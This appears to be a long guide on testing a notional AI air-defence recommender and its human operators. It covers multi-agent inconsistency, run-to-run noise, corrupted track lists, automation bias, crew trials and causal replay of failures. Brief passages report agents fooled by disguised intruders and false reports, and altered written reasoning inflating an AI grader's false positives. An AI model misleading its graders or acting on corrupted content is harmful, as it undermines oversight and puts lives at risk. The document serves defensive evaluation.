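| The set of connected systems is fixed | An ally's system joins after the test |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
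| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | The agent's memory changes while its software stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Subagents' plans conflict |
| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can check them |

Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from public documents and the general properties of agents, without testing a military system. Secret programmes may already have solved some of them. Designers can avoid several of them by giving an agent less freedom. If the air-defence recommender always receives the same fields and starts each engagement with an empty memory, testers can specify its inputs and repeat a run from the same starting point.

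Even when each agent passes its own tests, the team can behave differently in four ways:

- Emergence: the team does something that testers cannot trace to any one agent.
- Joint inconsistency: each agent's output is valid, but the outputs contradict one another.
- Propagation: an error passes from agent to agent and gains authority each time.
- Configuration: the way the agents are connected changes the result, even if the agents stay the same.

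*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) measured the effect of configuration in a simple simulation. Four defenders tried to keep two or four intruders out of an area. In one arrangement, a single language model commanded all four defenders. In another, each defender had its own model and bid for tasks, and an ordinary auction program settled any conflicts.

When Ullah and colleagues limited the defenders' radio range, the share of games in which an intruder got through rose by 18 percentage points for the central commander and fell by 2 for the auction team. The commander's increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 36 points. The commander's share was also 10 points higher when messages were lost in bursts, though that increase could be due to chance. The same average loss spread out at random changed it by no more than 2 points.

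False position reports from one defender also seemed to hurt the commander most. With false reports, intruders got through in 22 of 60 games when a low-cost model was in command, but in only 4 of 60 when the stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was. Testers therefore need to repeat these tests when either the model or the arrangement changes. Ullah and colleagues tested the network problems one at a time and paused the simulation while the models answered, so they did not measure what happens when false reports and slow answers coincide.

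### Three valid plans that cannot work together

Richard and colleagues illustrate joint inconsistency with a planning agent that has three subagents, one for supplies and support, one for strikes, and one for intelligence collection. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different timings and positions for the forces. Testing the subagents separately cannot reveal the conflict.

For example, suppose the three plans contain these conditions:

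- Support: the only refuelling aircraft is available from 07:00, so the strike cannot start earlier.
- Collection: the only drone must leave the target area at 05:30, so the latest images will be from then.
- Strike: the images must be no more than 60 minutes old when the strike starts.

Any two of these conditions can be met together, so a tester who compared the plans only in pairs would find no conflict. Under the support and strike plans alone, the drone could take images at 06:30 for a strike at 07:00. Under the collection and strike plans alone, the jets could attack at 06:00. The support and collection plans are also compatible. But all three cannot be met together, because they require a strike no earlier than 07:00 and no later than 06:30.

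The agent that combines the plans might still write a fluent order for a strike at 06:30. Staff officers who once coordinated the three plans themselves might have noticed the problem. To replace that check, designers can require each subagent to list its times, places and equipment in fixed fields, so that ordinary software can test all the conditions together. In this case the software would report a gap of 30 minutes, and the commander could decide whether to keep the drone in place until 06:00.

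Testers can check that software by planting known conflicts, some of which should involve two plans and others three. They should include sets of plans with no conflict to measure false alarms. They also need to compare the fields with the written plan, since the software will miss a condition that appears only in the prose.

A single model's output can also contradict itself. In one WARBENCH scenario, a dust storm had grounded the government's helicopters. DeepSeek-V3.2's response included this fact, but its plan relied on convincing the enemy that those helicopters were about to attack. The response also included a commitment to protect a hospital, yet it ordered troops to shoot at fuel cans near the hospital's courtyard.

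### Run-to-run variation

A language model can give different answers to the same input, even with settings meant to prevent this. Suppose the air-defence recommender wrongly ranks engagement first in 5 per cent of runs on a certain picture. By the earlier formula for runs without a failure, testers would need 59 runs of that picture to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

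An agent that works in several steps can vary more between runs, because each step depends on the last. If each of 20 steps has a 98 per cent chance of matching the previous run, the whole sequence has only a 67 per cent chance of matching. Many of these differences may be harmless, so testers should record whether the recommendation changed as well as whether the steps did.

Random variation can also make one design look better than another. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks with two set-ups that should have behaved identically at that stage. One scored 10 percentage points higher, but the difference was zero when they repeated the tasks. Another comparison showed an apparently statistically significant 18-point difference, but the repeat showed a 3-point difference in the opposite direction.

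Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared ten published results on designs for coordinating agents, taken from eight papers, with the run-to-run noise they had measured for one small model on one set of tasks. Seven results were below 12 points, the upper end of the plausible range for that noise. Nobody had measured the noise in the original experiments, and they say any of the published effects may be real. On a smaller set of airline tasks, they found almost no difference between the set-ups. Richard and colleagues cite this work more broadly, as showing that seven of ten recent designs had effects smaller than their own run-to-run noise.

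Testers should measure the noise in their own system before they compare designs, and they should use enough tasks to detect a difference. If one recommender succeeds half the time, detecting a 10-percentage-point improvement takes about 388 tasks per design when each design gets different tasks. Giving both designs the same tasks reduces this to about 249. For a 5-point improvement, the figures are 1,565 and 1,003.

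### Paired clean and corrupted pictures

The same pairing helps testers measure how errors in the track list affect recommendations. They write a situation, run the recommender on an accurate track list, then change one thing in the list and run it again. Suppose they do this for 100 situations. In 12, the recommender is wrong only with the corrupted list, and in 3 it is wrong only with the clean one. The error rate is therefore 9 percentage points higher with the corrupted lists. If the corruption had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time. Testers can run the clean lists twice to see how many answers change without any corruption.

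To find compound failures, the team needs four versions of each situation: clean, missing information, contradictory information, and both. Running each version of 60 situations five times takes 1,200 runs, or a little over three hours at 10 seconds each. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses a similar design for civilian tasks such as scheduling and travel. It tests every combination of two levels of tool faults and three levels of instruction changes, but runs each combination only twice, too few times to estimate how often a rare failure occurs.

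Only some corruptions should change the recommendation. *SIRIS* (2026) applies this idea to language models that judge simulation results. It pairs cases with the same flaw and the same initial recommendation, but the flaw makes that recommendation wrong in only one case of each pair. A model that objects to every flaw would therefore fail half the cases. For the air-defence aid, a stale friendly-track feed matters a great deal if an approaching aircraft has not answered IFF, but much less if it has just sent a valid reply.

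Testers should score the option that the recommender ranks first, regardless of its written explanation. *SIRIS* cites earlier work in which agents recognised a conflict in their information but still used the corrupted content. Written explanations can also mislead a model that grades the answers. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

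### Testing whether the recommender defers

When evidence is thin and there is time to gather more, the air-defence recommender should rank identification above engagement. The runs the team wrote for its 12-second rule already check this, and that the recommender still offers engagement when an attacker is close. Another case worth adding is one where the feed is stale but the aircraft has sent a valid IFF reply, in which the recommender should rank continued tracking first.

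The tests should also include clear attacks, with fresh data from several sources. Otherwise a recommender that always deferred would pass most of them. Suppose a recommender defers in 95 of 100 cases with thin evidence, but also in 40 of 100 clear attacks. Testers should report both rates, because the first looks excellent but the second would leave the airfield exposed.

The scoring must make it worthwhile to wait. Suppose a correct engagement earns one point and both a wrong engagement and a deferral earn none. Guessing then always scores at least as well as deferring. If a wrong engagement costs five points, a recommender that engages a track with a 60 per cent chance of being hostile would score

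0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

on average. Deferring would now score better unless the chance was above 83 per cent. The size of the penalty is a decision for commanders, since it depends on how they weigh a friendly aircraft against a damaged airfield. For a track less than 60 seconds away, deferring should carry a penalty too.

The format of the evidence may matter as much as its content. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) found that language models often made almost no use of correct sensor data given as numbers. Testers can therefore write the same fact in different ways, such as "age: 30" and "this feed is stale", and check whether the ranking changes. For a rule as precise as the 12-second limit, it is safer to have ordinary code check the age and correct the ranking. Testers would then try to get an unsafe ranking past that code.

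Deferring can also be the wrong response to deception. When Ullah and colleagues showed the defenders' models pictures of intruders disguised as birds, the stronger model left intruders unpursued in about 60 per cent of its decisions, compared with 1 to 16 per cent before. The models had the intruders' speeds, and some intruders were flying faster than any real bird. A one-sentence warning that intruders might look like birds reduced the stronger model's figure to between 0 and 25 per cent, but the weaker model still often ignored the disguised intruders.

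As with any repair, a red team should then try disguises that the warning does not mention. Testers should also include real birds, in case the warning makes the models treat them as targets.

### Following an error from agent to agent

Small changes in wording can make an error look like an established fact. One agent may write "possibly hostile, unconfirmed", the next "assessed as hostile", and the last simply "hostile". If each handover has a 20 per cent chance of dropping the caveat, and no later agent restores it, 49 per cent of reports will have lost it after three handovers. A program that checks the format of each message would not detect the loss, because "hostile" is a valid entry.

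Testers can plant an unconfirmed report at the start and record its wording at every handover. They should then plant the same report at later points, to see which agents correct it and which make it sound more certain. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies communication between language-model agents by introducing faults deliberately, because many such faults are too rare or too dependent on timing to wait for. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can alter messages between agents, calls to the model and calls to other software. The tool saves matching records of the clean and altered runs, but testers still have to compare them by hand.

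If agents choose their own sources, testers also need to record what each agent reads. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that an agent may never encounter the evidence that contradicts a planted error. Suppose testers mark a friendly jet hostile and leave a valid IFF reply in another database. If an agent reads the reply and still recommends firing, it has weighed the evidence badly. If the agent never opens that database, its search is at fault, and the designers could fix this by including the IFF reply in every track list.

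## Testing the operators together with the system

The watch officer is the last safeguard against the air-defence aid's errors. Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence does not guarantee human oversight. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI system does not justify confidence if it works well alone but confuses its operators. Testers therefore need to present trained officers with planted compound failures and count how many the officers catch before giving the order to fire.

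### How a human check can fail

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the officer follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to intercept a friendly jet. In an error of omission, the officer does nothing because the aid gave no warning, as when the fusion engine drops an attacker's track and nobody looks for it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

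Officers can also lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An officer who has spent an hour approving rankings instead of following every departing jet by hand may not know that a jet is still out, and would then have nothing to check a wrong recommendation against.

Even an alert officer needs time to check the aid's output. Suppose the aid first shows an unidentified aircraft 30 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres a second, so that it will arrive in 120 seconds. If the aid takes 20 seconds to rank the options and the unit needs 60 seconds to stop an attacker, the officer has 40 seconds to check. A radio call to a pilot takes 25 seconds, so the officer has time to call one aircraft but not two.

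The pace of recommendations matters too. If one arrives every 20 seconds and a proper check takes 30 seconds, the officer can check only 20 of the 30 recommendations that arrive in ten minutes. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

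Faster software could also help. If the aid ranked the options in 5 seconds instead of 20, the officer would have 55 seconds, enough for two radio calls. But the benefit would disappear if commanders used the time saved to handle more targets.

### Experiments with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these ten rounds, participants then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

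The chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

But switching was not always a mistake, because about half of the advice was correct. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 right answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. A trained watch officer would start with more skill.

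In 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which people could find the right answer by looking carefully at the picture. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background, the researchers found that cadets switched to the AI's answer in 8.3 per cent of rounds when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. Military education may explain the gap, but the researchers say they cannot prove it.

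They also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds, which probably overstates the problem. The cadets did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions, so they should have received AI advice in about 524 rounds. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the correct advice and who had nothing to change.

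Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, although its advice was no more accurate. A good test result could likewise make officers trust an aid in conditions that the tests never covered, so testers should tell crews which conditions they did not test.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two other experiments, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the aid. The gap was especially clear when a strike would cause heavy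 collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias but urges caution about a single study.

The Australian Army Research Centre also describes a project in which people made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations and did not necessarily give weight to the AI aid's data. These results are good evidence against the assumption that military users will approve whatever a machine recommends, but they are much less informative about compound failures. People who prefer a human source may still fail to spot a wrong recommendation. The West Point analysis also left out the rounds most like a compound failure, in which participants could not check the advice for themselves, and the cadet experiment could not measure errors of omission.

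### When automation does more of the work

Older research compared degrees of automation. For example, an alarm that names the problem is more automated than one that only sounds, and one that also advises a response is more automated still (*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*).

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* summarises a meta-analysis of 18 such studies by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues. More automation improved performance while the automation worked but made performance worse when it failed. They named this result the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". The average rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was 0.51, where 1 would mean that every increase in automation brought an improvement. For performance after a breakdown it was −0.34, and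 for situation awareness −0.29.

The trade-off was sharper in six studies comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, although the second figure appears to rest on only two studies. The air-defence aid also goes from analysing information to selecting an action when it adds a recommender to the fused picture.

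Most participants in the 18 studies were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of their plant and got different results. With more automation, the operators' situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. The failures were in the plant, such as a valve that did not close, while the software that guided the operators kept working. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and it measured awareness by asking which readings were important, not what they were. Each condition had only eight crews, so even if all eight had caught a fault, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of missed faults would have been 31 per cent.

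These criticisms are fair, but they do not show that the lumberjack effect applies to professionals. A crew test for the air-defence aid can avoid the same problems by planting faults in the aid itself, measuring ordinary performance and asking officers about the current situation.

### When the officer sees the same wrong picture

The officer is not an independent safeguard if the screen and the recommender both use the fusion engine's track list. When that list marks a friendly jet as hostile, the screen shows a hostile symbol, the recommender ranks interception first, and its explanation cites a hostile track. Because all three agree, the officer can read them carefully and still miss the error.

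A second source has to reach the officer by another route. It might be the raw camera image, a radio call to the pilot or a telephone call to the neighbouring unit. Testers can look for such sources by changing one jet's identity in the fusion engine and recording what else changes on the officer's console. Anything that stays the same may be a useful check, though a jammer could still block it.

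Suppose the officer catches 80 per cent of wrong recommendations when a second source is available and 20 per cent when it is not. Without one, the officer might still notice that an aircraft is flying too high or too slowly for a missile. Suppose too that the aid gives more wrong recommendations when the links are down, because it has lost some of the same information:

| | Second source available | No second source |
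|---|---|---|
| Encounters with a wrong recommendation | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations the officer catches | 80% | 20% |
| Encounters in which the officer accepts a wrong recommendation | 0.2% | 8% |

The aid is wrong ten times as often during an outage as with working links, but accepted errors are 40 times as common because the officer also catches a smaller share of them. A tester who applied the 80 per cent catch rate measured with working links to an outage would predict accepted errors in 2 per cent of encounters, when the true figure is 8 per cent.

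If a tenth of all encounters happen without a second source, the officer accepts a wrong recommendation in 0.98 per cent of all encounters. More than four-fifths of those errors happen during outages. Overall, the officer catches only 48 per cent of wrong recommendations, but would catch 80 per cent in a test with working links.

Adding another officer would not solve the problem if both looked at the same screen. If each caught 20 per cent of errors and their misses were independent, they would catch 36 per cent between them, less than half of what one officer catches with a second source. They would probably catch fewer than that, because they would miss many of the same errors.

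More explanation could even make matters worse. In the Israeli study, extra detail removed people's reluctance to rely on the aid. That helps when the detail is accurate, but detail drawn from a corrupted track list could persuade an officer to accept a wrong recommendation. Kahn and colleagues warn that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust, and cite a review that favours designs prompting users to verify advice independently.

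### Designing the crew test

The team should finish testing the aid alone and freeze its software before bringing in crews. Richard and colleagues point out that evaluators can judge operators' reliance on a system only if they know how well it performs. An officer who overrules half of an aid's recommendations is too suspicious if the aid is nearly always right, but may be acting sensibly if it is often wrong.

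A reasonable crew test would use 24 trained crews in a simulator, each with two watch officers so that one can take over from the other. Every crew works four watches:

1. with the aid and working links
2. with the aid and degraded links
3. without the aid, with working links
4. without the aid, with degraded links

Four watches can be run in 24 different orders, so each crew can have its own. This keeps practice and tiredness from favouring any condition. In the watches without the aid, crews keep the radar, camera, IFF set and radios but lose the fused identities and ranked options.

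Each watch contains 40 encounters, and one includes a planted compound failure, such as a late friendly track combined with a missed IFF reply. The crews know that the exercise may include faults, but not which ones or when. For each failure, testers should record what evidence was available to the officer. If nothing on the console or the radio could have revealed the error, the miss counts against the whole system, not the officer.

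In half the watches, the fault occurs during the last hour of a night shift. In the other half, it occurs within ten minutes of a change of officer, and the outgoing officer doesn't mention the IFF trouble, as happened on the Gettysburg. With only 12 faults of each kind per condition, the test could detect only a very large effect of fatigue or a poor handover.

The number of crews limits the main comparison too. For an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, the test needs about ten crews per condition if the catch rates are 80 and 20 per cent, and about 82 per condition if they are 80 and 60 per cent. These figures assume different crews in each condition, and using the same crews throughout may reduce them somewhat.

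Realistic fault rates are harder to arrange. Suppose the aid gives a wrong recommendation once in 1,000 encounters in service. The 24 crews would have 1,920 encounters with the aid, so a test at that rate would produce about two faults. One fault per watch gives enough data but is 25 times the assumed service rate. Such frequent faults could make the crews look better than they are, because people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, according to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite.

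As a compromise, crews can train with an accurate aid for several days, so that they see hundreds of good recommendations before the first planted fault. Testers can also include some watches with no faults and save the debriefing until the end. They should report how each crew handled its first fault separately from the later ones. If crews miss many more first faults than later ones, the first-fault results are the better indication of how crews will perform in service.

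### What to measure

Testers need at least five measures:

| Measure | What testers count |
|---|---|
| Detection | Planted faults that the officer notices, as shown by words or actions |
| Time to detect | Seconds from the first available evidence to the officer's first sign of doubt |
| Wrongful acceptance | Wrong recommendations that the officer follows |
| Wrongful rejection | Correct recommendations that the officer overrules |
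| Recovery | Detected faults after which the crew restores the right identity in time |

Testers should count how often operators detect a fault separately from how often they accept a wrong recommendation. An officer may notice that the link is stale and still order the unit to fire, or may reject a wrong recommendation for an unrelated reason. Testers should also count recoveries separately, because an officer who distrusts the screen may have no other way to identify the aircraft.

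The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all the rounds analysed, and in an adjusted 8.3 per cent of the rounds in which the advice was wrong. The second measure is more useful for a safety test, because the first will be low if the aid is rarely wrong, however careless its operators are.

Average detection times can mislead in a similar way. If six of ten officers notice a fault after 20 seconds and four never notice it, the average among those who noticed is 20 seconds. It is better to report that 60 per cent noticed within the 40 seconds available.

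Testers can measure situation awareness by pausing some simulations, blanking the screens and asking the officer which aircraft are friendly, how old the link data is and what each aircraft will do next. These questions may prompt the officer to look more closely afterwards, so testers should not ask them shortly before a planted fault.

### Crews that expect faults

People in a test know they are being watched, and many will expect a trick. Including long periods in which the system is accurate and delaying the debriefing reduce this problem but cannot remove it. The results are still useful as a rough upper limit on how well crews detect faults. If crews who are looking for faults miss half of them, there is little reason to expect a tired crew on an ordinary night to do better.

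A good result in a simulator is hard to interpret. Crews may be more suspicious there than in service, but they may also try less hard because nobody can die. Testers can check for both effects by planting a few faults in routine training, with the commander's approval and no live weapons, and comparing the share that crews catch with the share they catch in the simulator.

### Comparing the aid with unaided crews

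An AI aid that sometimes misleads its operators may still be better than no aid, because staff without AI also lose track of aircraft, misread reports and get tired. Half the watches in the crew test therefore run without the AI for comparison.

Suppose unaided crews misidentify an aircraft in 3 per cent of encounters when links are working and 6 per cent during outages. If a tenth of encounters happen during outages, their overall error rate is 3.3 per cent. Crews with the aid have a lower overall rate of 0.98 per cent, not counting correct recommendations that officers overrule. But during outages their error rate is 8 per cent, higher than the unaided crews' 6 per cent.

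The best choice may then be to keep the aid but turn off its recommendations when the links fail. If crews performed as well as unaided ones during outages, the overall error rate would fall to 0.78 per cent. Testers would need to run this arrangement as a separate condition, because an officer who loses the recommendations during an attack may do worse than one who never had them. Crews would also need regular practice without the aid to keep their error rate during outages at 6 per cent.

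## Telling an interaction from separate failures

After the runs, the test team can use the table of failure rates to check whether two stresses do more harm together than separately. Recordings of each run help the team find where in the chain the problem began.

### Adding the separate effects

Suppose the team runs the notional air-defence aid 100 times in each of four conditions and counts the wrong recommendations. These figures are invented:

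| | No decoys | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| No jamming | 2% | 5% |
| Jamming | 6% | 31% |

Jamming alone adds 4 percentage points to the baseline of 2 per cent, and decoys alone add 3. If the two effects simply added up, the aid would be wrong in 9 per cent of runs with both. It is wrong in 31 per cent, an excess of 22 points. The team can get the same figure in one step:

31 − 6 − 5 + 2 = 22

Some of that excess could be luck. The standard error measures how much the figure would typically vary if the team repeated the whole test. For failure rates p₁ to p₄ and n runs per condition, it is

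√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)) ÷ n]

With 100 runs per condition, the standard error is about 6 points and the 95 per cent range for the excess is roughly 11 to 33 points, so the interaction is clear. With 20 runs per condition, the standard error is about 13 points and the range is −3 to 47, so the two effects might just be adding up.

A team that checks every pair of its ten conditions makes 45 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about two pairs would look like interactions by chance, so the team should confirm any surprising pair with new runs.

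### Adding or multiplying

The team could also compare ratios. Jamming triples the baseline failure rate and decoys multiply it by 2.5, so multiplying the effects gives a predicted rate of 2 × 3 × 2.5, or 15 per cent. The observed 31 per cent is above both predictions. But if the aid had been wrong in 12 per cent of runs with both stresses, that would have been 3 points above the prediction from adding the effects and 3 points below the prediction from multiplying them.

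Whether two factors interact can depend on whether their separate effects are added or multiplied. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) cites a study in which lung cancer affected 0.11 per cent of people who had neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone and 4.5 per cent with both. The
 last figure is 3 percentage points higher than adding the separate effects predicts, but only 78 per cent of what multiplying them predicts. The paper also notes that if two factors each have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales. A report that jamming and decoys interact therefore means little without the scale used and the failure rates with neither, with each alone and with both.

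The additive scale is better for deciding what to fix. If a new filter removed the effect of decoys in the case with 12 per cent, it would prevent 6 wrong recommendations in every 100 runs under jamming and 3 without jamming. In ratios, the filter would seem less useful under jamming, because it would cut the failure rate by 50 per cent with jamming and by 60 per cent without it.

The multiplicative scale helps show whether two stages fail independently. Suppose the aid gives a wrong recommendation only when the fusion engine misses a jet's friendly identity, which happens in 20 per cent of runs, and the vision model mislabels the jet, which happens in 10 per cent. Both happen in 2 per cent of runs, as expected if the failures are independent. Jamming raises the first rate to 60 per cent and decoys raise the second to 25 per cent, so the aid fails in 6 per cent of runs with jamming alone,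 5 per cent with decoys alone and 15 per cent with both. The combined rate is 6 points higher than the 9 per cent obtained by adding the two separate increases to the baseline, even though neither stress has made the other stage worse.

The invented result of 31 per cent is about twice the 15 per cent figure, which may indicate some further link between the stages. But 100 runs per condition are too few to confirm this. The baseline has only two failures, so the plausible range for the ratio of 31 to 15 is roughly 0.3 to 13. The team would need more than 600 runs per condition to rule out independent stages.

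Analysts who rely on standard software can miss this interaction. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, tests for interaction on a multiplicative scale. On these data, that test would show no significant interaction (a p-value of about 0.3), even though the excess of 22 points is clear. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interaction on both the additive and multiplicative scales, and cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals in which only one gave an additive measure.

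Testers can also use the four rates to show that some situations go wrong only when both stresses are present. VanderWeele and Knol explain that subtracting both single-stress rates from the combined rate gives the minimum share of such situations, here 31 − 6 − 5, or 20 per cent. Unlike epidemiologists, testers can check this directly by running the same 100 situations in all four conditions. Even then, the result would not mean that the stresses act on each other. A jammer can block the report that would have exposed a decoy, for example, without making the decoy itself more convincing.

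*Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* extends the additive measure to three or more factors, provided none of them is protective. Jamming may violate that assumption for the aid, since it could block a false report as easily as a true one. Testing three stresses also requires eight conditions, compared with four for two stresses. With failure rates of around 20 per cent and 100 runs in each condition, the standard error of the three-way excess is about 11 points, so only a very large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

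### Recording each stage

To find out why the combination is dangerous, the team needs to know what each stage received, what it calculated and what it passed on. The Department of Defense calls this cognitive instrumentation. It recommends building the recording tools into the system, so that testers can tell a coding error from a weak algorithm, poor training data or a faulty sensor. For one failed run with a friendly jet, the record might look like this:

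| Stage | Received | Calculated | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF set | Noise | Jamming likely | "No reply" |
| Neighbouring unit | Echoes from the jet and a decoy | Friendly track follows the decoy | Friendly track 5 km from the jet |
| Fusion engine | "No reply" and a distant friendly track | No friendly report matches the jet | "Unknown, approaching" |
| Recommender | Unknown track 50 seconds away | Written reason: no friendly identity | Engagement ranked first |

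The first row shows a fault that would not be visible in the final output. The IFF set detected the jamming but passed on only "no reply", so the later stages could not distinguish a jammed jet from a silent one.

Each entry also needs its source and time of measurement. Richard and colleagues note that even a complete record of the data the aid was using when it went wrong does not show which data caused the error. The Department of Defense says that the volume of data can overwhelm testers, and that recordings may not be enough to explain what an AI component did.

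Blaming the first stage that went wrong can mislead, according to *SETA* (2026), which describes a way to trace faults through chains of AI components. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) planted faults in the messages that reach simulated payment agents, along with other faults that did no harm. Blaming the earliest late or missing message identified the cause in only 7 per cent of the episodes with a single harmful fault. In an earlier version without the harmless faults, the same rule scored 100 per cent because there was nothing else to blame. A team that tests its own diagnostic method should therefore plant some harmless faults too.

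### Replaying a run with corrected inputs

A better way to find the cause is to change one thing and see whether the failure goes away. The team restores the failed run to just before a stage produces its output, replaces that output with the ground truth, and reruns the rest of the chain.

In the recorded run, two outputs were wrong, the missing IFF reply and the neighbour's misplaced track. Suppose the fusion engine normally marks an aircraft as friendly if either source identifies it. Commanders who fear spoofed replies might require both sources to agree instead. Replaying the run under each rule gives:

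| Output replaced by the truth | Either source is enough | Both sources must agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | Engage | Engage |
| IFF reply | Hold fire | Engage |
| Neighbour's track | Hold fire | Engage |
| Both | Hold fire | Hold fire |

Under the normal rule, the failure needs both faults, so repairing either one prevents it. Under the strict rule, either fault is enough to cause the wrong recommendation, so no single repair prevents the failure. A team that tried only one repair at a time under the strict rule would wrongly conclude that neither fault mattered.

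The strict rule would also change the failure rates, perhaps to 2 per cent at baseline, 40 per cent with either stress alone and 60 per cent with both. The excess would then be 60 − 40 − 40 + 2, or −18 percentage points. It is negative because many runs would have failed under either stress alone, not because the stresses protect the aid from each other. A team that looked only for positive excesses would miss these runs.

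Sharma found the same pattern in the payment episodes. Repairing one message at a time identified the cause in all 126 episodes where the loss required two faults together, but in none of the 70 where either of two faults was enough. Searching for the smallest group of repairs that removed the loss identified the cause in every episode of both kinds. These agents followed fixed rules, so every replay was exact, and no group needed more than two repairs. In a real chain, replays may vary and a group may need more repairs. With ten outputs to correct, there are 10 single repairs, 45 pairs and 120 triples, so the team should try the singles and pairs before the triples.

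A correct repair can also make things worse. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, paid people to correct the outputs of three components in a system that wrote captions for images. The share of satisfactory captions changed as follows:

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Object and activity detector | 68.0% |
| Caption writer | 59.3% |
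| Caption ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the ranker helped more. The components interacted on individual images, even though the three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, as they would if there were little interaction. In one image, after people removed a computer that the detector had wrongly listed, the new caption described a teddy bear as a person. Nushi and colleagues explain that later components are sometimes tuned to make up for the mistakes of earlier ones. The aid could have the same problem if its engineers had tuned the fusion engine to discount an overconfident vision model and then improved the model.

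### Replays with a language model

A language model's output varies from run to run, so a replay may succeed by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if any of several replacements turns a failure into a success. But if a recommender would recover unaided in 20 per cent of replays, five useless replacements would still produce at least one success 67 per cent of the time.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) solves this by also replaying the uncorrected action the same number of times and subtracting its success rate. Suppose the recommender is right in four of five replays with a corrected track and in two of five with the original. The correction then gets credit for 40 percentage points, not 80. Five replays of each are too few for a firm conclusion about one run, so the team would need more replays or an average over many failed runs.

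Canale and Soulis used the method to test whether AI models could diagnose failures by agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. Each model could replace one action in each of 62 failed runs. The best of the 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, but no model could repair five of the failures. They caution that a successful repair may not correct the earliest cause. If the aid holds fire after the team corrects the recommender's input, the original fault could still lie several stages earlier.

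Replaying a run from a changed step also makes every later random choice afresh. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) shows that an irrelevant early step can therefore seem important, because replaying it gives a later, decisive step another chance to go right. To avoid this, Shah looks for the latest step at which trying again still changes the result. Exact replay is difficult with hosted models, but Shah found that a local model running one request at a time with a fixed random seed repeated itself exactly.

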